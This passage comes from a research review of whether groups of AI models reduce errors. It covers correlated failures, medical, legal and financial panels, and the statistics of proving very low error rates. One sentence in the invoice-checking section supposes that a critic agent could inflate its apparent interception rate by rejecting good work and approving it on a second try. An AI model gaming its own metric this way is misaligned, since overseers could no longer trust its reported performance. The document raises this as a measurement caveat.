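Rewording the prompt does little to make errors independent. Kohli's panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes with the original prompt, 2.17 with rephrased instructions, and 2.15 with the order of the labels reversed. In Ding's study, students wrote their own prompts, and an average of two or three students tested each question. On 28% of the science questions, gpt-4.1 was consistently wrong for every student who tested the question.

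Giving agents different methods may help slightly more. Fortuna and Bertalanič had each agent in a mixed team break the Fermi problem down in a different way, which reduced the error by 4.6%. But they tested six prompt changes, and after allowing for that, the gain could be due to chance. Raising the temperature to get more varied answers changed the error by about 1% at most.

The strongest argument is for giving agents different evidence, since an earlier chart can expose a misprint that no rewording of the question would reveal. None of these studies measured how much different evidence reduces shared errors. When Fortuna and Bertalanič gave agents a fixed list of reference values, the error grew, but those agents also had to list factors for a calculator to multiply, a method that had already made answers worse. They did not test looking up facts for each question.

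### Training models to err differently

Developers can also train models together so that each learns to solve problems the others miss. In *CORE*, Mishra, Aubakirov and colleagues (2026) trained small models in two rounds. Each model first tried a problem twice on its own. If any attempt succeeded, the system turned that solution into a hint without the final answer, and each model tried again, usually with the hint. Training rewarded correct answers and varied solutions, with a bonus for models that failed at first but succeeded with the hint.

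Two small Qwen models took a school mathematics test without hints after training on no more than 1,000 problems. With two attempts each, at least one model solved 99.54% of the problems, compared with 60.05% before training. Individually, the trained models solved 93.0% and 93.3%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 0.47% of the problems, and both actually failed on 0.46%. Before training, both failed on about 40%, compared with an expected 19% if their failures had been independent. This is the clearest sign that training can remove the correlation between models' failures.

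The effect was weaker on harder problems. On competition mathematics, both trained models failed on 19.2% of problems, compared with the 7.7% expected if their failures had been independent.

The 99.54% also counts a problem as solved if any of four attempts is right, so it isn't the accuracy of a working system, which would still need a verifier to pick out the right attempt. Mishra and colleagues tested majority voting on 193 problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. A vote among three trained models solved 81.2%, compared with 78.45% for the best of them alone. That difference is about five problems, which could be chance, and the vote still got almost one problem in five wrong.

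## Results in medicine, law, finance and business software

Most of the studies so far tested mathematics, puzzles or general knowledge, but researchers have also tried groups of models in fields where mistakes can have serious consequences. Most of these tests use exam questions or published cases with known answers, though a few involve real work, such as daily stock picks and financial reports. The lowest overall error rate any group of models reached in these tests was about 1 in 20.

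### Examination questions

That rate comes from *Collaborative intelligence in AI* (Shaikh, Jeelani-Shaikh and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 325 practice questions for the US medical licensing exam to a council of five copies of GPT-4. When the five disagreed, another GPT-4 call summarised their reasons, asked about the point in dispute and put the exam question to them again, repeating this until all five agreed.

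In an earlier study of the same practice questions, GPT-4 alone was right 86–90% of the time, depending on the stage of the exam. The council's first majority vote was right on 91.7% of questions and its final answer on 94.7%, which left 17 wrong. Where members initially disagreed, discussion corrected 10 of the 19 wrong majority votes and overturned only one or two correct ones. But agreement took about two to four rounds on average, and a vote over the same number of answers, without discussion, might have fixed some of the same mistakes.

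On 10 questions, none of the council's members started with the right answer, and the council never reached it. Choosing a correct first answer whenever there was one would therefore still have left an error rate of about 3%.

On seven of those ten questions, all five members gave the same wrong answer immediately. If a hospital had accepted only unanimous first answers and sent the rest to a doctor, about 1 in 37 of the accepted answers would still have been wrong. The council always ends its discussion in unanimous agreement, even when it is wrong, so that agreement cannot be used to detect errors.

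*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested 15 models on 305 four-option legal questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone got 29 wrong, while a vote among all 15 models got 48 wrong. For all but five questions (98.4%), at least one model chose the right answer.

The gap between that figure and Gemini's 90.5% consists of 24 questions that Gemini got wrong and at least one other model got right. A perfect selector would gain all 24, but it would have to determine, without the answer key, when to reject Gemini's answer and which of the other 14 models' answers to use instead.

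Some of those right answers may also be luck. If 15 people guessed at random, at least one would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions. The models' answers weren't random like this, since the models that missed a question usually picked the same wrong option. Still, the share of questions that at least one model gets right is a poor measure of a group's knowledge, because adding even a bad model can never lower it.

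The vote failed on 43 questions that at least one model got right. On 22 of these, no more than three of the fifteen models had the right answer, so that answer could not win. The vote also gave two models that were right less than 60% of the time the same weight as the others. A vote among only the four strongest models, which scored 86–91%, might do better.

A few of the failures are weak evidence of the models' ability. Some questions referred to a document that the models hadn't received or to a recent court ruling, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

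Multiple-choice questions also make models look more reliable at legal work than they are. When the 15 models wrote their own answers to 737 other questions, none averaged above about 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1 for factual agreement with an expert's answer. In a sample of these answers, only about half of the legal sources the models cited were correct. The rest were the wrong sources or didn't exist.

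### Diagnosing difficult cases

Doctors have to gather the facts that an exam question would supply all at once. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a simulation of this process. A doctor or an AI system reads a few sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A separate model with access to the full case file reveals only what each question or test would uncover.

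Microsoft's system for this task, MAI-DxO, has one model play five doctors. One ranks the likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one objects to wasteful tests, and one checks the panel's work for consistency. In the most accurate version, several panels work separately and another panel chooses the final diagnosis. These are the results with OpenAI's o3:

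| System | Right | Cases wrong | Average medical cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | 65 | $7,850 |
| One panel | 81.9% | 55 | $4,735 |
| Several panels | 85.5% | 44 | $7,184 |

The gain from one panel could be chance, but the gain from several panels was too large for that.

A panel that orders tests can improve on a vote by collecting different evidence. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel considered poisons a patient might find in a hospital, asked about hand sanitiser and confirmed the diagnosis with a test for toxic alcohols.

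It isn't clear how much of the gain came from having a panel, because o3 alone received only a minimal prompt. A single agent told to look for evidence against its first idea might have found the sanitiser too.

The best version of MAI-DxO was still wrong on about 1 case in 7, though these cases were unusually hard. Twenty-one general doctors, working without colleagues or reference material, were right only 20% of the time on the 56 newest cases. All the patients were ill, so the test can't measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in a healthy person.

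When one model plays every role, it can bring the same gap in its knowledge to all of them. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?*, instead built a panel from o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The three discussed each case, and a supervising model then wrote a ranked list of diagnoses. The table shows how often the top diagnosis was right:

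| System | 498 rare-disease cases | 165 complex cases |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 37.6% | 32.1% |
| Best panel of three copies | 36.6% | 35.8% |
| Mixed panel | 39.3% | 36.4% |

The mixed panel did best on both sets but was wrong on more than 60% of cases. On the complex cases, it got 60 right, and three copies of o4-mini got 59. On the largest of the three groups of rare-disease cases, which had 370 cases, Gemini alone scored slightly higher than the mixed panel (36.2% to 35.7%). Three copies of Gemini did worse on that group than Gemini alone.

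Groups seem to help weak models more than strong ones. MAI-DxO raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across the models that Nori and colleagues tested, but one panel raised o3's accuracy by only about three points. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) concludes that councils are especially useful when the individual models are weaker than the leading ones.

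*Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (2026) is a large comparison of agent systems with single models. According to Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) in *AI Consilium*, the agent systems were only moderately more accurate, although they used more than ten times as many tokens and took more than twice as long.

### When a panel overrules its correct member

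A panel can also miss a correct diagnosis that a simpler system would have found. Yuan and colleagues counted the cases in which the best single model or the best panel of copies listed the correct diagnosis and the mixed panel didn't. These made up 7–14% of cases in three of the study's four groups. The mixed panel still gained more correct diagnoses than it lost.

In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) looked for the point where such losses happen. They ran six medical multi-agent systems on 2,400 questions, many of them about scans or tissue samples, and had another model audit the discussions. Some panels beat a single copy of the same model, but many did worse than the single copy when that model was already strong.

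In 5.1% of runs, at least one agent had the right answer but the panel adopted the majority's wrong answer. For example, an agent in the role of radiologist correctly identified enlarged fluid-filled spaces in a patient's brain, but two others classified the spaces as normal, and the panel adopted their reading.

When a system first combined its agents' answers, it suppressed a correct minority about 4% of the time. This rose to 17–19% in the second and third rounds, probably in part because the cases that need more rounds tend to be those on which agents disagree.

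Always siding with the minority or the specialist wouldn't solve the problem. On one pelvic scan, two specialists kept the right answer, but the system followed the agent titled "radiologist", which had the wrong one. A prompt had given the agent this title, so it was no evidence that the agent knew more about scans than the others. Zhu and colleagues found this kind of deference to an agent's role in 29% of runs.

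A false observation can also spread from one agent to the others. In one case, an agent chose the right answer to a question about a tissue photograph but mistook a label in the picture for a surgical clamp. Later agents relied on that description instead of looking at the photograph again, and the panel unanimously chose a wrong answer.

These rates are rough. Medical experts reviewed 200 of the failures that the auditing model flagged and disagreed with 48. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) also quotes a much higher rate for suppressed minorities, 24–38%, from what appears to be an earlier version of the same study.

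### Trials with clinicians and patients

A model's answer affects a patient only through what a clinician does with it. Bokov and colleagues describe a 2026 randomised trial in which clinicians made better diagnoses with AI help than with ordinary reference material, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. But the trial didn't show that clinicians and AI together did better than the AI alone. In an earlier experiment they cite, deliberately biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and showing them visual explanations didn't solve the problem.

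The largest test with real patients in this section used one model rather than a group. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 clinics in Kenya to work with or without a model that commented on their notes. They enrolled 9,691 patients in 2025 and checked whether treatment had failed within 14 days.

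Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the AI and 2.0% without it. After allowing for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial rules out a large harm, and a modest benefit remains possible. The AI did improve clinicians' notes, including the diagnoses and treatment plans they recorded.

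Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with the model's most serious warnings. They rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only about 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. The experts thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow it was justified in just 28% of cases.

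A group of models might have lowered the 4% rate of bad advice. But if clinicians often ignore good advice, as these ratings suggest, removing the model's remaining errors would do little for patients by itself.

### Stock picks

The clearest result in finance comes from live forecasts. In *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026), a trading system collected daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US stocks between February and November 2026. All three models agreed on whether to buy or sell a stock on a given day 189 times. Zhang could score 177 of these shared recommendations by whether the price rose or fell over about the next month.

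The three models were right 60.1% of the time on average, and a majority vote among them was right 59.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the vote would have been right 64.9% of the time. The effective number of votes was 1.03, so the second and third models added almost nothing.

The reason is that more than 95% of the models' joint calls were unanimous buys, both in calm markets and after a fall. Unanimous buy calls are all right if the stock rises and all wrong if it falls, however different the models' reasoning. Their agreement still had some value, because the stocks they all favoured rose 7–9 percentage points more often than stocks in the study overall.

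Zhang's figures probably overstate how much the models agree, because they leave out days when any of the three advised holding the stock. DeepSeek advised selling in 27.5% of all its calls, but rarely on days when the other two both advised either buying or selling.

Adding independent models would reduce errors in stock prediction only slowly. If each model is right 60% of the time, a majority vote needs about 130 independent models to bring the error rate down to 1%. Some of the events that move a stock over the next month also haven't happened yet when the models answer.

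Zhang also tried giving the models different jobs. One policy was to buy a stock when a combination of all three favoured it and sell when DeepSeek alone advised selling. Zhang calculated that this gained about $5 million on $36 million of purchases. But without two of the stocks, it would have lost money, and Zhang had developed the rules on the same data used to calculate the gain.

### Why an interception rate is not an error rate

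Matching invoices to payments usually has a right answer, so it is a better task for a group that checks its work. In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) describe a financial analysis system that their company, Isotopes AI, runs. It has more than 50 agents with separate jobs. Planners decide in advance what an acceptable result must contain, and the user approves the plan. Other agents then write and run the code, and critics that use a different developer's model can veto the result.

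A veto sends the work back for another try. In one job, a critic noticed that the invoice numbers were missing from a set of healthcare invoices. The agents needed four tries to extract the numbers.

The company reports that the system intercepts over 90% of errors before users see them. The figure comes from 522 sessions of real use:

| What happened | Sessions |
|---|---|
| The work passed the first time | 130 |
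| The agents corrected it after a critic objected to the code | 337 |
| The agents corrected it after a critic objected to a chart | 7 |
| The agents corrected it after a critic objected to the final result | 7 |
| The user rejected the result | 41 |

The "over 90%" figure seems to include the 130 sessions that passed the first time and so had nothing to intercept. The critics dealt with 351 of the 392 sessions that needed correction, or 89.5%.

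Even a correct interception rate doesn't tell a user how many errors remain, because that also depends on how many there were to begin with:

$$\text{final error rate} = \text{initial error rate} \times (1 - \text{interception rate})$$

About 75% of sessions needed correction, and the critics missed 10.5% of those, so users rejected the result in 7.9% of all sessions, or 1 in 13. If only 1% of sessions had needed correction, the same interception rate would have left about 1 bad result in 950 sessions. With 75% needing correction, the critics would have to intercept 99.987% of errors to leave only 1 bad result in 10,000 sessions.

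The interception rate is uncertain because nobody checked whether the critics' objections were correct. If half of their 351 successful objections were false alarms, there were only about 216 real errors, and the critics caught 81% of them. A critic could raise its apparent interception rate by rejecting good work and approving it on the second try.

The final 7.9% isn't quite an error rate either, because it counts what users rejected. It would include a chart rejected for its colours but not a wrong total that a user accepted.

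Vijayaraghavan and colleagues also ran a small test with a known answer, in which nine invoices differed from the expense records by $40. A single model found the $40 difference in 6 of 10 tries and was equally confident in all ten. When they asked it to check five of its correct answers, it changed three to wrong ones. The group of agents was right in 18 of 20 tries, an error rate of 10%. With so few tries, its advantage over the single model could be due to chance.

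Finding a mistake also helps only if the system acts on it. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* describes cases where a system correctly concluded that the criteria weren't met but still made the wrong final decision.

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues think most of the results users rejected involved unclear requests, personal taste or facts the agents didn't have, so they expect more critics to add little. They recommend that a person review every result for uses that need an error rate below 1%.

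## How a near-zero error rate could be shown

The team of agents that compared invoices was right in 18 of 20 tries. Even 20 out of 20 would have been consistent with an error rate of 14%, because a system with that error rate gets through 20 tries without an error about 5% of the time. Low error rates are hard to measure because a short test usually produces no errors, whether the true rate is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

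### The rule of three

Suppose a system answers *n* independent questions and gets them all right. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to *e*⁻ⁿᵖ when *p* is small, and *e*⁻³ is about 0.05. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

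| Questions answered without an error | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the figure in the last row for ordinary software. Most tests of language models belong near the top of the table. Zellinger and Thomson used 500 problems, and Qwen3 kept about 460 of them. Even if it had made no mistakes on those, the upper limit on its error rate would have been about 0.65%.

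Tests for harmful output have the same weakness. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a model that produces something harmful on 1 prompt in 1,000 would get through a well-known set of 313 prompts without a failure 73% of the time. It would get through the largest set the paper reviewed, which has 2,100 prompts, about 12% of the time.

Every error makes the required test longer. To show an error rate below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 47,400 questions if one answer is wrong and 63,000 if two are. The tester also has to fix the length in advance. Suppose a tester plans 30,000 questions, extends the test to 47,400 if there are any errors, and extends it to 63,000 if there is more than one. A system with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000 would then pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* avoids this problem by using limits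 that stay valid whenever the tester stops, but they require a somewhat larger sample.

A system also has to be much better than the target to pass the test reliably. A system that is wrong once in 20,000 questions meets a target of 1 in 10,000 but has only a 22% chance of answering 30,000 questions without an error.

### Two readings of the million-step run

MAKER, which chose each move in the Towers of Hanoi by vote, made 1,048,575 moves without an error. If each move counts as an independent trial, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3 errors per million moves.

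The result looks much weaker if the whole run counts as a single trial. A system that completes the puzzle only 5% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding on a single try, so one success shows, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is above 5%.

Both readings are right because they express the same limit in different units. A system that gets 3 moves in a million wrong on average has about a 5% chance of making a million moves without a mistake. A million trials is less evidence than it sounds because the task itself is a million moves long.

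The difference matters for conclusions about other tasks. If the moves are independent and equally hard, the limit also applies to shorter puzzles, and one with 1,000 similar moves would fail at most 0.3% of the time. Without that assumption, the run provides little evidence about them. For example, if the model's provider ran a faulty version that garbled long lists on half of all days, a run on a day without the fault would contain a million correct moves and no sign of the problem.

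The formula for MAKER's votes predicts a success rate of 99.9%. Showing this rate from whole runs alone would take about 3,000 runs without an error, and showing even a 95% rate would take 59.

The votes suggest that the system was somewhat more accurate than the puzzle required. Meyerson and colleagues report that a weaker rule, under which the first answer to get three votes wins, would also have solved the puzzle perfectly. But repeating the puzzle would only test the same million positions, so a second test should start from different ones.

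### Wrong answer keys

The rule of three assumes that the tester knows the right answers. If the answer key is wrong on 1 question in 200, even a perfect system will appear to have an error rate of 0.5%.

Vendrow and colleagues had to discard 26 of the 300 questions they drew from GSM8K and 27 of the 300 from SVAMP, another set of school arithmetic problems. On the original SVAMP questions, 77% of the models' apparent errors came from faults in the benchmark.

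A tester can remove most of these false errors by reviewing every question on which the system disagrees with the key. This takes little work for an accurate system because there are few disagreements. But it misses the questions on which the system and the key give the same wrong answer.

The method Vendrow and colleagues used had a similar limitation. They gave each question to several models and inspected it if at least one model's answer didn't match the key. They acknowledge that this would miss a faulty question if every model agreed with the key.

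Human experts make mistakes too. Vendrow and colleagues compared their corrections with an earlier expert review for 100 of their high-school mathematics questions. The two differed on one question, where an expert had accidentally replaced a right answer with a wrong one. An answer key with 1 error in 100 is good enough for most purposes, but it can't show that a system makes only 1 error in 10,000.

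Careful cleaning also leaves fewer questions. The fifteen cleaned benchmarks contain 3,000 questions in total, so a perfect score on all of them would show an error rate below 0.1% for that mixture of questions. A perfect score on the largest, which has 274 questions, would show only that the error rate is below 1.1%.

Rabanser and colleagues had even fewer tasks for one of their tests, a simulation of airline customer service. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, which left 26. An agent that completed all 26 could still have an error rate of almost 11%. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) used simulated data to study how statistical guarantees fail, because real test sets were too small to show whether a guarantee was wrong.

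### Running the same question several times

Running each question several times shows whether an agent's success is repeatable. Rabanser and colleagues ran each of *T* tasks five times and recorded the share of successful runs on task *t*, written *p̂ₜ*. Their measure of consistency is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(2\hat p_t-1\right)^2$$

A task scores 1 for consistency if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. An agent that always fails therefore gets a perfect score, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy.

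Another measure, pass^k, is the chance that all of *k* runs succeed. It is much stricter than pass@k, the chance that at least one does. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, while another always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth. Both are 90% accurate, but over five runs the first has a pass@5 of 99.999% and a pass^5 of 59%, while the second scores 90% on both. A designer can use the gap between the two measures to see how much there is to gain from choosing well among repeated answers.

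Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly over two years of model releases. The gains were moderate in customer service and close to zero on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled simulated technical faults well, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded without a change in meaning.

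Consistency over five runs does not show that the error rate is near zero, because a system that fails a task one time in 100 still has a 95% chance of succeeding in all five.

Repeated runs also can't replace new questions. Suppose a system always fails on 1 question in 1,000 and never fails on the rest. If a tester ran 300 questions 100 times each, there would be a 74% chance that the sample included none of the questions it fails, and all 30,000 answers would then be right.

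### The argument from aircraft software

Aircraft engineers faced these problems long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight computer with at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a computer would average about ten billion hours between failures. Waiting for one failure would take more than a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

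Multiplying the failure rates of separately tested parts gives the chance that they all fail together only if they fail independently. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, three programs vote, and each fails about once in a million executions. If they fail independently, two or more fail together in about three of every trillion executions. At one execution per second, the system would have about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

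The same mistake is easy to make with agents. Suppose tests show that each of three agents is wrong on at most 1 question in 1,000. Multiplying these rates gives a limit of about 3 in a million for a wrong majority, but the separate tests only guarantee a limit of 1.5 in 1,000, which is worse than the limit for one agent. This is because the three agents can make up to 3 errors per 1,000 questions between them, and each wrong majority needs only two. Showing the lower figure directly would require testing the majority's answers on about a million questions.

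A test with no joint failures doesn't prove independence either. In another example, two programs fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A 100-year test would probably still find no joint failures. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments like Knight and Leveson's, which found programs failing together, can disprove independence but can't confirm it at the failure rates that matter for aircraft.

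In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe. If a system has run for some time without failing, the observer should give it even odds of running that long again without failing. By that rule, a system that has answered 30,000 questions without an error has about a 50% chance of answering all of the next 30,000 correctly.

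Fixing errors as they appear helps less and less, because the faults that cause errors most often show up first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule that out except another long test.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, their million-year test shrinks to about 16 months. The exception applies to agents that calculate doses, which can answer 30,000 questions in parallel within hours, but not to flight controls. The hard part is then knowing the right answers. Littlewood and Strigini made this point in *Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on* (2011), which revisits their earlier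 argument. Faster computers had made very long tests feasible, they argued, so doubts about the test itself, including how it judges outputs, had become more important.

### Proof, operating history and combined evidence

The usual replies accept this arithmetic but bring in evidence that doesn't come from testing.

A proof can cover most cases and leave only the rest for testing. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* analyses this for ordinary programs. If a proof covers all but 1 input in 1,000, the program can fail on one in a million of the remaining inputs and still meet an overall target of one failure in a billion. Showing that takes about three million tests instead of three billion.

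A hospital could use the same idea. Suppose a proven program handles the dose whenever the patient's weight is typed, and agents read only the 1% of charts that are handwritten. Wrong doses would stay below 1 in 10,000 overall if the agents were wrong on fewer than 1 in 100 handwritten charts, and 300 of those charts without an error would be enough to show that.

In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler add that formal verification is practical only if engineers design the system for it from the start. Even then, it can't catch a weight that someone typed in the wrong unit.

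**Operating history** is convincing evidence when many copies of a product have been in use for a long time. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Such a record is evidence for a new product only if the new product is similar enough to the old one, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure similarity between programs. Even if a development method has worked ten times out of ten, an observer with no prior opinion would still put the chance that the next product falls short at 1 in 12.

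Several kinds of evidence together support a stronger claim than any one of them, but Littlewood and Strigini expected the gain to be modest. If a hospital's earlier experience were worth as much as 10,000 questions answered without an error, the hospital would still need 20,000 more to reach an error-rate limit of 1 in 10,000.

Their 2011 article suggests paying more attention to the *probability of perfection*, the chance that software has no faults. This could be useful for a panel of agents whose final check is a simple program. Suppose the agents give a wrong dose 1 time in 1,000, and the hospital has good reason to be 95% sure that the program catches every wrong dose. Even if a faulty program missed them all, the chance of a wrong dose getting through would be at most 0.001 × 0.05, or 1 in 20,000.

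This multiplication is safer than multiplying two error rates, because whether the program has a fault doesn't depend on which question comes up. The weak point is that someone has to justify the 95%. That may be possible for a short program, but it is hardly possible for a language model.

An organisation can also avoid depending on extreme reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite British guidance for nuclear plants that never assumed a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard for industrial safety systems highly recommends statistical testing for the strictest class of system but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability.

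### When a result lapses

A test result applies to one version of a system and one source of questions. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time because databases move, data formats change and tools get updates, so an agent can become less reliable even if its model stays the same.

Statistical guarantees for deferral fail in the same way. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports one test on new items in which a rule fell short of its guaranteed 99% in 30% of draws, though it was designed to fall short in at most 5%.

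A model update can require as large a test as the original system did. *RubricWorld* (2026) gives the number of previously right answers that must all stay right to show, with error probability α, that a change spoils at most a share ε of them:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

With α at 5% and ε at 1 in 10,000, this is again about 30,000. The hospital can reuse its old questions and answer key, which makes the second test much cheaper. But if developers have used those questions to improve the system, a good result on them is weak evidence that it will do well on new ones.

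### A test for joint failures

Suppose the hospital uses three agents from different developers. It gives a dose only if all three agree and sends the rest to a pharmacist. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the doses it gives are wrong, it could run the following test before relying on the system:

1. **Fix the system and the rules.** The hospital records the model versions, prompts and documents, and defines what counts as a wrong dose. It decides to test until the agents have agreed on 48,000 doses and to accept at most one wrong dose among them.
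2. **Use real cases.** It runs the agents alongside normal care without acting on their answers. It takes one dose per patient, because a wrong weight in a chart would affect all of that patient's doses.
3. **Build the key from separate evidence.** Two pharmacists work out each dose without seeing the agents' answers or each other's. They use a fresh measurement of the patient's weight in case the chart is wrong. A third pharmacist settles disagreements.
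4. **Grade everything.** The hospital checks unanimous answers as well as disputed ones, and records each agent's answer separately. It also measures the pharmacist's error rate on the deferred doses.

If each agent is wrong 1% of the time, the test needs about 49,500 cases. At 300 suitable cases a day, collecting them takes five and a half months. If each pharmacist spends two minutes on a dose, the answer key alone takes about 3,300 hours of work.

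The number of agents that are wrong on each case shows whether they share mistakes. The table compares what the hospital should expect if errors are independent with what it should expect if 1 chart in 2,000 also misleads all three agents in the same way:

| Agents wrong | Cases if errors are independent | Cases with shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48,030 | 48,006 |
| One | 1,455 | 1,455 |
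| Two | 15 | 15 |
| Three | 0.05 | 25 |

The shared mistakes raise each agent's error rate only from 1% to 1.05%, so testing the agents separately would hardly reveal these mistakes. In the joint test, the mistakes produce about 25 wrong doses, and the system clearly fails.

A system that is wrong once in 100,000 doses would pass this test about 92% of the time, and one that is wrong once in 10,000 would pass about 5% of the time. The hospital can stop testing at the second wrong dose, since the system can no longer pass. *CORE-RL* (2026) similarly proposes adding test cases only while a pass is still possible.

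The test would show much less about smaller groups of patients. If children receive 5% of the doses, even finding no errors in their roughly 2,400 doses would only show that their error rate is below about 1 in 800.

A second experiment can study rare causes of joint failure without waiting for them to occur. The hospital could copy 3,000 charts and plant a misprinted weight or unit in each. If the system never gives a wrong dose on these charts, that suggests it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 charts with such misprints. If 1 real chart in 2,000 has such a misprint, they would cause fewer than 1 wrong dose in 2 million charts. This estimate is reliable only to the extent that the planted misprints resemble real ones, and the hospital has to keep the altered charts out of the main count.

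After launch, pharmacists could check 100 randomly chosen answers a day, including unanimous ones. If a model update raised the error rate to 1 in 100, they would find a wrong dose after about a day on average. If it rose only to 1 in 1,000, finding one would take about ten days, during which the system would have given about three wrong doses.
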